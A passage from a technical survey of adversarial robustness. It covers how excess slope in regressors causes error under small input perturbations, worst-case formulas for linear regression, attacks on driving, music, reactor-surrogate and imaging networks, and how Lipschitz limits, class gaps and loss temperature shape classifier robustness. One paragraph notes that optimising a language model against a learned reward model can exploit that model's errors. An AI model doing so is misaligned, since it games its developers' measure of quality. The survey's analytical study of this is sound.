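A threshold could also come from how people use the forecast. If a town evacuates when the predicted wave exceeds two metres, a change from 1.9 to 2.1 metres matters more than one from 5 to 6. But the town is then using the regressor as a classifier, and the relevant distance is from the input to the boundary where the forecast equals two metres.

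Relative thresholds also exaggerate small changes near zero. A steering angle that moves from 0.1° to 0.2° has doubled, but no passenger would notice, so researchers who attack driving models use thresholds in degrees.

The limit on input changes, ε, needs similar care, because a regressor's inputs often come in different units. In *Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks*, Legashev, Zhigalov and Parfenov (2025) attacked a linear model of signal loss in a simulated 5G network and raised its mean squared error from 38.51 to 51.40. The data included distances in metres and received power in watts. Unless someone rescales the features first, the same ε can be negligible for distance and enormous for received power, which makes it hard to tell from the rise in error whether the perturbation was small.

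### The slope that accuracy requires

Write t(x) for the true quantity, and suppose that f is within a of t at both x and x + r. Then

|f(x + r) − f(x)| ≥ |t(x + r) − t(x)| − 2a

If the true quantity rises by 10 over a distance of 1 and the regressor is within 0.5 of it at both ends, the regressor must rise by at least 9. Any accurate regressor is therefore about as steep as the quantity it predicts, and making it flatter than that reduces its accuracy.

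The fault to look for is excess slope, meaning slope in the error function e(x) = f(x) − t(x). An attack that perturbs x by r results in an error of e(x + r). If |e| were at most a at every possible input, no attack could cause an error larger than a, however sharply e varied. So an attack can cause a large error only if the model is already badly wrong at some input close to x that is missing from the test set.

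Such inputs often lie in directions along which the training inputs never vary. Suppose the true quantity is x₁, and x₂ is zero in every training and test example. The regressor f(x) = x₁ + 50x₂ then has no error on the training or test set, just like the correct regressor f(x) = x₁, but changing x₂ by 0.1 changes its output by 5.

### Worst-case error in linear regression

For a linear regressor the worst perturbation has an exact formula. Leave out the constant term, which makes no difference here, and let the prediction be w·x and the residual y − w·x. A perturbation r changes the residual to y − w·x − w·r. Under a budget of ε, the term w·r can take any value between −ε‖w‖ and ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the norm dual to the attack's: the ℓ2 norm for ℓ2 attacks, and the ℓ1 norm for ℓ∞ attacks. The attacker picks the extreme that pushes the residual further from zero, so the largest squared error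 is

(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖)²

In *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, Ribeiro and Schön (2022) prove that the maximum squared error of a linear model under an ℓp attack of size ε is (|r| + ε‖w‖_q)², where r is the residual, w is the weight vector and 1/p + 1/q = 1. With w = (3, 4), r = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, an ℓ2 attack can raise the squared error from 0.25 to (0.5 + 0.5)² = 1, and an ℓ∞ attack can raise it to (0.5 + 0.7)² = 1.44.

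In logistic regression, the corresponding penalty shrinks toward zero as the margin grows, but a regressor has no margin. Even when its prediction is perfect, an attack still produces a squared error of ε²‖w‖². The table uses ε‖w‖ = 0.5.

| Residual | Squared error before the attack | After the attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 6.25 | 2.25 |

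Nor can a regressor lower its loss by scaling up its weights, as a classifier can, because its predictions would then be too large.

The formula assumes that y stays put when x moves. If the truth is itself linear, y = w*·x plus noise, then moving x by r moves the true value by w*·r, and the worst squared error against the new truth is

(|y − w·x| + ε‖w − w*‖)²

The damage now depends only on the excess weight w − w*, so no attack harms a regressor with exactly the right weights. Training on the first formula nevertheless penalises the whole of w. When the labels are noisy, this favours weights smaller than the true ones even with unlimited data, so the regressor becomes less responsive than the quantity it predicts. The first formula applies when r represents a corrupted measurement of an unchanged world, and the second when it represents a real change.

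### What adversarial training does to a linear regressor

Ribeiro and Schön show that minimising the worst-case squared error over w is a convex problem, so a solver can find the exact optimum. The worst-case squared error equals the ordinary squared error, plus 2ε‖w‖ times the absolute residual, plus ε²‖w‖². If the norm is ℓ2, the last term is the ridge regression penalty. For ℓ∞ attacks, the norm is ℓ1, as in the lasso, which drives many weights to exactly zero.

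The middle term makes adversarial training behave differently from ridge regression when the model can fit its data exactly. Take a single training example with input x and target y. The shortest weight vector that predicts the value p has length |p|/‖x‖₂, so the worst-case error under an ℓ2 attack is

|y − p| + ε|p| / ‖x‖₂

As p moves from 0 towards y, the first part falls at rate 1 and the second rises at rate ε/‖x‖₂. The best choice is therefore p = y, an exact fit, if the budget is smaller than ‖x‖₂, and p = 0 if it is larger. Ridge regression always stops a little short of y, because its squared residual is flat near zero and closing the last bit of the gap barely reduces it.

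The same thing happens with many examples, as long as there are enough weights to fit them all. When the budget is below a certain positive threshold, adversarial training returns the smallest weights that fit every training label exactly, including the noise, so it adds no robustness beyond what choosing those weights directly would give.

### More features than examples

Ribeiro and Schön set out to reconcile the view that high dimension causes adversarial examples with the view that large models are smooth. They studied linear regression with m features and n training examples. When m exceeds n, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and they used the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm.

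Suppose that the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, that the noise in y has variance σ², and that m and n are both large. Writing γ for m/n, the squared length of the fitted weights for γ > 1 is about

‖w‖₂² ≈ ‖w*‖₂²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1)

This shrinks as features are added. The table applies their formulas to ‖w*‖₂² = 2, σ² = 1 and an ℓ2 budget of 2. The last column gives their lower and upper bounds on the average squared error under attack.

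| Features per example | Squared error without attack | ‖w‖₂² | Squared error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 14 to 24 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11 | 54 to 96 |
| 1.1 | 11.2 | 11.8 | 58 to 104 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 11 to 21 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 0.31 | 4.2 to 8.0 |

Both errors peak where the model has just enough weights to fit the data, because it needs very large weights to do so. Beyond that point, adding features makes the model much more robust. With ten features per example, however, it is robust mainly because it hardly responds to its input. Its squared error is 2.9, while a model that always predicted zero would have a squared error of 3 and be immune to every attack.

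Ribeiro and Schön recognise that this setting often favours smaller models, so they also study one in which extra features help. Each feature is a noisy combination of 20 hidden variables that determine y. As they added features, the error on clean data kept falling and ℓ2 attacks became weaker, but ℓ∞ attacks grew steadily stronger. The attacks can move in opposite directions because the effect of an ℓ2 attack depends on the ℓ2 norm of the weights, while the effect of an ℓ∞ attack depends on their ℓ1 norm. In their experiments with independent features, the ℓ1 norm stayed roughly √m times the ℓ2 norm, where m is the number of features, and this factor cancels the shrinkage of the ℓ2 norm. They could not fully prove this and state the central step as a conjecture.

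Some of the growth comes from how the perturbation budget is set. In the simplest example, each of m features contains a small contribution from y, and the Euclidean length of the input stays constant as m grows. The best predictor gives every feature a weight of 1/√m. Its squared error is 1/m, and the ℓ1 norm of its weights is √m. With 10,000 features, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 can therefore shift the prediction by 1, which is the standard deviation of y. But a typical feature is only about 0.01 in size, so this perturbation is about as large as the feature it alters.

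If the budget is about 1% of a typical feature, the attack shifts the prediction by about 0.01 for any m. That shift is no more than the model's ordinary error with 10,000 features, but ten times its ordinary error with a million. Adding features makes the model more accurate but doesn't weaken the attack. This is a real vulnerability, though much milder than an error that grows without limit.

### Steering angles and music ratings

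In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) attacked networks that drive a car from camera images. In one example, a perturbation with ε = 2 changed the predicted steering angle from 0.1° to 21°. An invisible change to the pixels does not alter the correct angle, so practically all of the response is excess slope.

The main experiment used 14 videos of city driving from four datasets. The attack added a single perturbation, computed separately for each video, to every frame to disturb steering and acceleration together. It used full access to the networks, and an image counted as successfully attacked if the prediction moved by more than a preset threshold. The average change in steering was 29.2° for a network called CILRS, 25.6° for CILR and 3.54° for MotionTransformer.

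MotionTransformer looks far more robust, but its measured sensitivity depends on the attack. The strongest earlier attack tested changed its steering prediction by only 0.61°. A better search found a change almost six times as large, and an even better one might find a larger change. The attacks also ran on recorded video, where the steering cannot affect the next frame, so they show large errors in single predictions but not how a moving car would behave.

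*Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer, 2025) attacks networks that rate the emotions in film soundtracks. The data are 360 excerpts with expert ratings from 0 to 1 for eight qualities, such as tension and tenderness. The attack repeats the fast gradient sign step up to 1,000 times to push the prediction as far as possible from the experts' rating, while keeping every change to the input spectrogram within 0.001.

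Before the attack, each design had an average absolute error of 0.10 to 0.11 over ten training runs. Under attack, the predictions fell outside the 0–1 scale. Clipping the output to that scale would limit any error to 1. The perturbations may have been audible. Hoedt and colleagues estimate a signal-to-noise ratio of 32 to 37 decibels, and cite earlier work in which listeners could moderately perceive fainter perturbations, at around 40 decibels.

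One of Hoedt and colleagues' networks first predicts seven musical qualities, such as dissonance and rhythmic complexity, and then computes the emotions from those seven numbers alone. It was significantly more robust than the ordinary networks and about as robust as adversarially trained ones. A network with the same seven-number layer but no training on the musical qualities lacked this advantage, so the layer alone cannot explain it. Hoedt and colleagues attribute the robustness to the focus on features that people can interpret. But the robust network had also learned from the musicians' ratings of 5,000 song excerpts, and the extra data alone might have helped.

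### A heat exchanger and its surrogates

Engineers often train a network to imitate a slow physical simulation. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) attacked four such networks for a heat exchanger of a kind studied for advanced reactors. The 102 inputs are the speed and temperature of the fluid at the inlet and the heat entering through the wall at 100 points. The outputs are the pressure and three components of velocity at 3,977 points. All four networks had errors of 1.3% to 1.5% on 310 test cases.

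The attack changes very few inputs, but it may change each by a lot, to any value within one standard deviation of the training average. It searches by differential evolution, which repeatedly recombines the best candidates from a population and needs no gradients. For comparison, Roy and colleagues made 50 random changes per test case within the same limits. The table shows the results of altering one input.

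| Network | Output moved over 10% | Over 20% | Over 30% | Over 30%, random changes | Relative output change ÷ relative input change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 100% | 55.8% | 9.4% | 0.3% | 5.2 |
| NOMAD | 87.0% | 54.2% | 8.6% | 0.0% | 5.9 |
| S-DeepONet | 100% | 51.9% | 17.1% | 0.3% | 7.5 |
| POD-DeepONet | 100% | 71.3% | 24.5% | 0.6% | 7.9 |

No single-input attack moved any output by more than 40%. The same attack on MIMONet therefore succeeds always, rarely or never, depending on the threshold for success. Attacks that altered three inputs moved S-DeepONet's output by more than 30% in 94.5% of cases, compared with 1.0% for random changes.

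An accurate model can also produce ratios as large as those in the last column. If a model has 102 inputs of equal size and the true output is proportional to one of them, changing that input by 50% changes the input vector by about 5% and the output by 50%. The ratio is ten, even though the model has no error. Roy and colleagues measure how far the output moves from the original prediction, but they do not compare the new output with a new simulation of the altered conditions. We therefore can't tell from the table whether a large ratio reflects excess slope or a correct response.

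Part of the response is probably correct. For three of the four networks, every successful single-input attack changed the inlet speed or temperature. The pressure lost in a channel grows roughly with the square of the flow speed, so raising the speed from 4.0 to 4.77 metres per second, which the attack permits, would increase that loss by about 40%. The random control does not show how much of the response is correct, because a random choice among 102 inputs picks the speed or the temperature only about once in 50 tries. Most of the control trials therefore altered inputs that matter much less.

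The results for S-DeepONet are better evidence of genuine error. When Roy and colleagues tested the other networks on the single-input attacks that had succeeded against S-DeepONet, those networks' predictions changed by more than 30% in only 2% to 6% of cases. If the true flow had changed that much, the predictions of three other accurate surrogates should usually have changed too.

The limited variety of the training data may explain these errors. The heat along the wall always follows a sine curve, and only its height varies. The 100 heat values therefore vary along a single direction, and the data don't determine the networks' slopes along the other 99. A sine curve with one point displaced is unlike every profile in the training set. Roy and colleagues argue that the attacked inputs stay within the range of the training data, but this is true only of each value separately. Most of S-DeepONet's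 sensitivity to the heat values was to the last few it reads.

Rim, Suri and colleagues likewise traced the tsunami network's instability to a few directions. For any input, they rewrote a ReLU network as a fixed matrix plus a second matrix that depends on the input and has a rank lower than the number of layers. The perturbations found by projected gradient descent lay largely along the directions that the second matrix amplifies most. Removing those components stopped the perturbed input from causing large changes in the forecast.

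In what they call an impossibility result, Roy and colleagues also prove that a surrogate that closely matches both the simulation and its derivatives must be at least nearly as sensitive as the simulation. Under the theorem's assumptions, the surrogate is accurate throughout a neighbourhood of the original input, so a perturbation within that neighbourhood that changes the surrogate's output also changes the simulation's. The theorem does not establish whether such a surrogate must make large errors.

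### Image reconstruction

Some regressors output a whole image. For example, a fast medical scan records fewer numbers than the image has pixels, and software has to infer the rest. The measurements are Ax plus noise, where x is the image and A is what the scanner does to it, and the task is to recover x.

Antun and colleagues, in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019), found that tiny perturbations produced severe artefacts in the reconstructed images, and concluded that deep learning typically yields unstable methods. Genzel and colleagues disagreed in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (2020), after finding that networks were about as stable as classical methods.

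The slope of the true solution matters here because it can be very large. Suppose the scanner weakens some fine pattern in the picture by a factor of 1,000. A method that restores the pattern must multiply that part of the measurements by 1,000, which turns a measurement error of 0.001 into an error of 1 in the picture. A method that leaves the pattern out is stable but misses real detail. A network trained on measurements without noise reduces its error by restoring the pattern, but if the training measurements contain enough noise, it achieves a lower error by leaving the pattern out.

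*Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) cites theoretical evidence that networks cannot stably compute highly accurate solutions, even when the scanner's operation is linear. But it shows that networks can be very robust relative to the noise level when noise is high and nobody can expect such accuracy.

Both experimental findings may therefore hold for the networks tested, but "typically" is too strong if well-trained networks can match classical methods. A fair comparison would hold accuracy on clean measurements fixed and attack each method with perturbations designed for it. It would also check whether an artefact is consistent with the data, by applying A to the faulty image and comparing the result with the perturbed measurements. If they agree to within the noise, the measurements could not distinguish this image from the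 true one, and the instability comes from the problem itself. If they disagree, the network has produced an image that is inconsistent with its input.

### Regressors as objectives

Engineers also use regressors to choose inputs. They train a surrogate to predict how a design will perform, then search for the design with the best prediction. In *Optimization by Directional Attacks*, Bouchet and Vidal (2025) use attack algorithms for this search. At each step, the attack looks for a small change to the current design that moves the network's output in the desired direction. The attack was unreliable on its own, so they combined it with a slower search with guaranteed convergence. The combination was faster than standard methods on three test problems. The guarantee applies to the network's output, and the system it models may behave differently at the chosen design.

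The surrogate is again f = t + e, where t is the true performance and e is the error. Gradient ascent follows the sum of their gradients. If the gradients are perpendicular, and the true performance's has length 1 and the error's has length 3, a step of length 1 raises the prediction by √10, or about 3.2, but raises the true performance by only 0.32. The other nine tenths of the predicted improvement is error. A search for high predictions moves mostly along the steeper gradient, which here is the error's, whereas a random step favours neither.

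For a search that finds the best prediction, there is a simple limit on the harm. Let x̂ be the input with the highest prediction and x* the one with the highest true performance. Since f(x̂) ≥ f(x*),

t(x*) − t(x̂) ≤ e(x̂) − e(x*)

The loss in performance is at most the surrogate's error at x̂ minus its error at x*, where error means predicted minus true performance. If the absolute error is at most a at every input the search can reach, the loss is at most 2a. A low average error on test data does not guarantee a small loss, because the search can select the rare inputs whose performance the surrogate overestimates most.

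A learned reward model is a regressor in the same position. Developers train it to predict how highly people would rate an answer, then train a language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. No one intends an attack, but unless the developers add a limit, the answers can move far from those that people have rated. Optimisation can then exploit the reward model's errors on these distant answers, as well as its excess slope near the rated ones.

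## Why a classifier's robustness depends on where its boundary lies

In a regressor, excess slope directly causes error. A classifier's robust radius is the distance in input space from an input to the nearest decision boundary, and the slope of the score alone does not determine it.

### Dividing every score by a constant

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) shows that rescaling a network's scores can lower its Lipschitz constant without changing its robustness. Take any network g that computes one score per class, and let L be its Lipschitz constant, which is finite for ordinary feedforward networks. The network f = g/L is then 1-Lipschitz (its Lipschitz constant is at most 1). Dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest, so f and g give every input the same label. They therefore have the same accuracy, the same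 decision boundary, the same adversarial examples and the same robust radius at every input.

Béthune and colleagues show that every classifier an ordinary network can represent has a 1-Lipschitz version. Contrary to a common belief, then, limiting a network's Lipschitz constant does not stop it from representing complicated classifiers. They accept that the limit does restrict regression, since no 1-Lipschitz function can follow a target such as y = 3x.

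### Two functions on a line

Suppose each input is a single number, with one class at −1 and the other at +1. The functions tanh(1000x) and x − 0.99 both classify the two points correctly. The table also shows how well each would do as a regressor if the true quantity were y = x for every x between −1 and 1.

| | tanh(1000x) | x − 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest slope | 1,000 | 1 |
| Decision boundary | x = 0 | x = 0.99 |
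| Robust radius at −1 | 1 | 1.99 |
| Robust radius at +1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Regression error at −1 and +1 | almost 0 | 0.99 |
| Largest regression error between them | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| Change in output from x = −0.01 to x = 0.01 (true change 0.02) | 2.00 | 0.02 |

As a classifier, the steep function is as robust as it can be at both points together, while an input change of just over 0.01 is enough to make the gentle one misclassify +1. As regressors, both can be wrong by almost 1. The gentle function has that error everywhere, but its output changes exactly as the true quantity does when the input is perturbed. The steep one is right at −1 and +1, but near zero a tiny change in the input swings its output from one extreme to the other.

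Adding 0.99 to the gentle function makes it a perfect regressor. This also moves the decision boundary to 0 and raises the smaller robust radius from 0.01 to 1, without changing the slope anywhere.

### Margin divided by slope

Slope does limit what an attacker can do once the margin is known. Suppose that f has slope at most L throughout the budget, so that |f(x + r) − f(x)| ≤ L‖r‖ whenever ‖r‖ ≤ ε, and suppose that the margin |f(x)| exceeds Lε. Then

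|f(x + r) − f(x)| ≤ Lε < |f(x)|

The score f(x) must move by at least the margin, |f(x)|, to change sign. If no perturbation within the budget can move it that far, the label stays the same for all of them. If L bounds the slope of f everywhere, the robust radius is at least |f(x)|/L. Rescaling f multiplies the margin and the slope by the same factor, so this ratio stays the same.

A large ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant rules out adversarial examples nearby, but a small ratio doesn't show that there are any. For example, tanh(1000x) has a margin of 1 at x = 1 and a Lipschitz constant of 1,000, which guarantees a radius of only 0.001, although the decision boundary is at x = 0, a distance of 1 away.

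Petersen and Zech prove a local version that can guarantee a much larger radius. It uses L, the largest average rate at which the score changes between x and any point within a chosen distance R. No perturbation shorter than both R and the margin divided by L can change the label, and one may choose the R that gives the best guarantee. For tanh(1000x) at x = 1 with R = 1, the score drops from 1 to 0 between x = 1 and x = 0, an average rate of 1, and no other point within that distance gives a higher rate. The guaranteed radius is therefore 1, exactly the distance to the boundary. The steep stretch doesn't reduce the radius because it lies at the far end of the interval.

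With more than two classes, an attacker can lower the winning score and raise a rival's at the same time. If each score has slope at most L, the gap between two of them can shrink by at most 2L‖r‖. The robust radius is therefore at least

(f_k(x) − max_{j≠k} f_j(x)) / 2L

where k is the winning class. For scores of 3.0, 2.2 and 0.5 with L = 1, the gap to the runner-up is 0.8 and the guaranteed radius is 0.4. The factor of 2 allows for a perturbation that lowers one score as fast as it raises the other. If one perturbation cannot do both at full speed, the true radius is larger.

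Both formulas require a value for L. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is likely to exist, and the product of the layers' norms is often far too high to be useful. AlexNet's product is nearly 800,000, so a lead of 10 in the scores guarantees a radius of only about 0.000006.

Béthune and colleagues therefore build the limit into each layer. They use orthogonal weight matrices, which never lengthen a vector, and units that sort pairs of values instead of replacing negative values with zero. The whole network is then 1-Lipschitz, so for each input, half the gap between the two highest scores gives a radius within which the predicted class is guaranteed not to change. This radius requires no extra computation, but its size still depends on where the boundary lies.

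### The signed distance function

For any decision boundary, the signed distance function is a score function that makes the guarantee exact. It gives each input its distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other.

This function is 1-Lipschitz. Let D(x) be the distance from x to the boundary. If x and y lie on the same side and z is the boundary point nearest to y, then

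D(x) ≤ ‖x − z‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ + D(y)

and the same holds with x and y exchanged, so the two scores differ by at most ‖x − y‖. If x and y lie on opposite sides, the straight line between them crosses the boundary at some point z. The scores then differ by D(x) + D(y), which is at most ‖x − z‖ + ‖z − y‖ = ‖x − y‖.

Since L = 1, the guaranteed radius is |f(x)|, the actual distance to the boundary. Suppose the positive class fills a disc of radius 2 around the origin. The signed distance function is then f(x) = 2 − ‖x‖, and the point (1.2, 0.9), whose length is 1.5, has a score of 0.5. The gradient has length 1 almost everywhere and here points straight away from the boundary, so an attacker who steps 0.5 against it lands on the boundary at (1.6, 1.2). One gradient step therefore finds the smallest possible attack. Béthune and colleagues don't regard this as a weakness and suggest that it may make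 the model easier to interpret.

A boundary that runs very close to the data also has a signed distance function with a Lipschitz constant of 1. This function gives nearby inputs small scores, which accurately reflect their small robust radii. The shape of the boundary doesn't change the Lipschitz constant either. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce the signed distance function of a Koch snowflake, a curve with many corners, after four rounds of subdivision. They could use ordinary regression because the target's slope never exceeds 1.

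Among classifiers with the highest possible accuracy, the signed distance function of the best boundary provably offers the largest robustness guarantees. Nobody can construct this function directly, because that would require knowing the most probable label of every input.

### Empty space between classes

The function tanh(1000x) is steep near x = 0, but it makes a good classifier when all the inputs lie at −1 and +1, because an attacker who can move an input by at most 0.5 cannot bring it near the steep part. A regressor for y = x has no such gap between its inputs, since every value between −1 and 1 can occur and has its own correct answer.

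If a regressor's output rises by h over an interval where the true quantity rises by only w, its errors at the two ends differ by h − w, so at least one of them has size (h − w)/2 or more. For example, between x = −0.01 and x = 0.01, tanh(1000x) rises by 2 while the true quantity rises by 0.02, so the error at one end is at least 0.99. When the target is continuous, excess slope anywhere among the possible inputs therefore means error at a possible input. A classifier can have the same slope in the gap between classes, where it causes no errors.

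Lassance, Gripon and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures*, argue against limiting the slope everywhere because they expect a good classifier to change sharply near the boundaries between classes and smoothly elsewhere. Their simplest example has two training points of different classes and a function that is constant on each side of the plane halfway between them. The function jumps at the plane, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant, but its slope is zero within half the distance between the points of either one. They propose measuring the slope only within a chosen radius of the training data.

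They also calculate how many pairs of training images would conflict with a given Lipschitz constant if a network had to output exactly 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. They conclude that the training error cannot reach zero unless the constant is larger than about 4. This calculation treats the classifier as a regressor with targets 0 and 1. A network that outputs 0.51 for the correct class and 0.49 for its rival assigns the same label, and switching between those values needs only a fiftieth of the slope.

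This contrast between classification and regression depends on there being a gap between the classes. If a town evacuates when waves reach two metres, waves of 1.99 and 2.01 metres belong to different classes, so some inputs must lie close to any accurate boundary. A regression target that takes only a few widely spaced values leaves gaps just as separate classes do.

### How far apart image classes are

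Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the gaps between classes in four image datasets. For every training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. All distances are in the ℓ∞ norm, with brightness from 0 to 1. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes.

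| Dataset | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Usual budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

A boundary halfway between the closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images would be 0.106 from each, more than three times the perturbation budget. SVHN has the least room, since half its smallest distance is 0.047 and the budget is 0.031.

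The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few bad images. One SVHN photograph appears twice in the training set, labelled first as 1 and then as 5, and another is clearly mislabelled. Restricted ImageNet contains three photographs that appear under both the cat and dog labels. No classifier can be right about both copies of such a photograph, but these cases are very rare. Yang and colleagues removed three of SVHN's 73,257 training images.

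They then prove that a gap between classes is enough for a classifier that is both accurate and robust to exist. Suppose that any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. For each class i, define a score

f_i(x) = (distance from x to the nearest member of class i) / r

and choose the class with the smallest score. By the triangle inequality, moving x by some distance changes its distance to any class by no more than that, so every score has slope at most 1/r. Now let x belong to class y. Its score for y is 0, and its score for every other class is at least 2. A perturbation shorter than r changes each score by less than 1, so the score for y stays below 1 and all the others stay above 1. The classifier therefore labels x correctly under every perturbation shorter than r.

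For CIFAR-10 the scores would have a slope of at most 1/0.106, or about 9.4. That number is not significant in itself, because without the division by r the same classifier's scores would have a slope of at most 1.

Petersen and Zech show that a ReLU network can label every example in any finite two-class training set correctly, with no adversarial example within half the smallest distance between the classes. For m examples with d coordinates each, a width of order dm and a depth of order log m are enough. Ignoring constants, that width is about 47 million for a training set the size of MNIST, which gives the network enough room to store every training image.

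### What the existence theorem leaves open

The theorem requires a gap between the classes across all images that could occur, but Yang and colleagues measured the gap only in the datasets. A larger collection might contain an image of a dog that is closer to an image of a cat. They acknowledge this and argue that such pairs must be rare, since the test sets contained none apart from the discarded images.

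The classifier in the proof also measures distances to every member of each class, including images that nobody has collected. With only the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new image the label of the closest training image. A new photograph of a cat may be 0.3 from the nearest training dog and 0.4 from the nearest training cat, so the nearest-neighbour classifier would label it a dog even if there is a wide gap between the classes. The gap means that a robust boundary exists, but it doesn't determine where to draw that boundary among images the training set doesn't cover.

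To check that standard networks can represent such a classifier, Yang and colleagues included the test images in the training data. Under attack, these networks still classified 99.98% of images correctly on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10. Because the networks were trained on the test images, this shows only that a robust and accurate network exists for those images. Networks trained without them are far less accurate under attack, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the training methods.

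Yang and colleagues' measurements weaken one argument that accuracy and robustness must conflict. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem in which any highly accurate classifier is easy to attack. The data have one strong feature that is occasionally wrong and many weak features, each following a bell curve centred at r for one class and −r for the other. The curves overlap, so there is no gap between the classes. The result also requires an attack budget of at least 2r, enough to move every weak feature from one class's average to the other's. Yang and colleagues point out that the usual budgets are much smaller than the gaps between classes in real image datasets.

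Distance in pixel values is a poor measure of similarity. In the ℓ∞ norm, two images are far apart if they differ strongly in even one of CIFAR-10's 3,072 values, so two photographs can easily be far apart even when both show cats. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can take it well outside the usual limit on perturbations without changing what people see in it. Yang and colleagues warn that perturbations limited by such norms are only a small part of what an attacker might do.

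### Learning random labels

Béthune and colleagues tested how much a 1-Lipschitz network can represent by training it on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small colour photographs in 100 classes, with every label replaced by a random one. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.002.

A network with a slope limit of 1 reached 99.96% accuracy on the training images but only 1% on new images, the same as guessing among 100 classes. The limit evidently did not stop the network from learning a boundary complicated enough to memorise the data. This does not contradict the law of robustness, because that law concerns functions whose values come close to the labels, and this network only had to put its scores in the right order.

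They trained the same design with two losses. One was cross-entropy, the usual logarithmic loss, and the other, which they call HKR, rewards a large average margin and heavily penalizes any margin below a chosen value. The table gives the share of training images that the networks classified correctly, with and without a guaranteed ℓ2 radius.

| Loss | Correct | Correct, with a guaranteed radius of 0.14 | Correct, with a guaranteed radius of 0.28 |
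|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 99.9% | 38.2% | 2.1% |
| HKR | 99.8% | 91% | 19% |

The two networks have the same slope limit and almost the same accuracy, yet one has a guarantee of 0.14 for more than twice as many images. Some of the difference may come from the scores rather than the boundaries, since a guarantee can understate the true radius. Even so, 91% is surprisingly high for random labels. Béthune and colleagues explain that the network can give each image a radius of up to half the distance to the nearest image with a different label. Randomly labelled images also have gaps between classes, so neither a gap nor robustness on the training set shows that a classifier has learned anything that applies to new images.

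### The temperature of the loss

If 1-Lipschitz networks can represent any boundary, why did they have a reputation for low accuracy? Béthune and colleagues blame, in part, a setting of the loss that most software leaves at 1. With two classes and labels y = ±1, cross-entropy with temperature τ is

log(1 + e^(−τyf(x)))

A 1-Lipschitz score cannot exceed the distance to the boundary, so an image 0.1 from the boundary has a margin of at most 0.1. The table shows, for two images, how much the loss falls when training raises yf(x), the score in favour of the correct class, by 0.2.

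| Change in yf(x) | Effect on the label | Fall in loss, τ = 1 | Fall in loss, τ = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.1 | becomes correct | 0.100 | 25.6 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | was already correct | 0.071 | almost 0 |

At τ = 1, moving a safely classified image further from the boundary lowers the loss nearly as much as correcting a misclassified one. Training will therefore leave some images on the wrong side if that gives others a larger margin. At τ = 256, which Béthune and colleagues used for the random labels, the loss falls almost only when training corrects mistakes or widens very small margins.

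As τ approaches zero, training maximises the average of yf(x), which is negative for wrong answers. Béthune and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier can be wrong almost half the time even when the classes don't overlap.

The table shows results for 1-Lipschitz networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different temperatures and tested on new images. "Guaranteed" means that the margin rules out any successful attack within the budget, and "under attack" gives the accuracy after projected gradient descent. The true robust accuracy should lie between the two.

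| τ | Accuracy | Guaranteed, ε = 0.14 | Under attack, ε = 0.14 | Guaranteed, ε = 0.42 | Under attack, ε = 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8% | 30.8% | 52.5% | 2.0% | 38.8% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 44.6% | 53.5% | 23.1% | 45.7% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 43.3% | 48.2% | 29.3% | 40.4% |
| 0.25 | 40.6% | 37.0% | 39.5% | 29.7% | 35.1% |

The networks all had the same slope limit, but their accuracy ranged from 40.6% to 62.8%. A higher temperature improved accuracy but reduced the share of images with a large guaranteed radius. It also made the guarantees less informative. At τ = 8 and ε = 0.42, they showed only that the true robust accuracy was between 2.0% and 38.8%. These networks were trained without altered copies of the images. With such copies and a well-chosen loss setting, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% accuracy.

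Multiplying the score by a temperature τ has the same effect on the loss as allowing a Lipschitz constant of τ, so training can raise the effective temperature of a network that has no slope limit. This will continue for as long as training lowers the loss towards zero, because the loss approaches zero only if the scores grow without limit in favour of the correct class on every training example. Two examples with different labels are a fixed distance apart, so the slope between them must also grow without limit. For inputs at −1 and +1, increasing λ in the score λx always lowers the loss but leaves the boundary at 0.

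Béthune and colleagues observed this growth in a convolutional network trained on MNIST. Over 25 passes through the data, the largest operator norm among its layers increased fivefold, while accuracy on new images stayed at around 99%. A steep score in a trained classifier may therefore result from long training rather than from a boundary that lies close to the data.

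## Where trained classifiers place their boundaries, and why

A gap between classes leaves room for a robust boundary, but training doesn't necessarily put the boundary in the middle of the gap. To find out where the boundary lies, researchers have to measure robust radii in networks too complicated for an exact calculation.

### Measuring the radius with DeepFool

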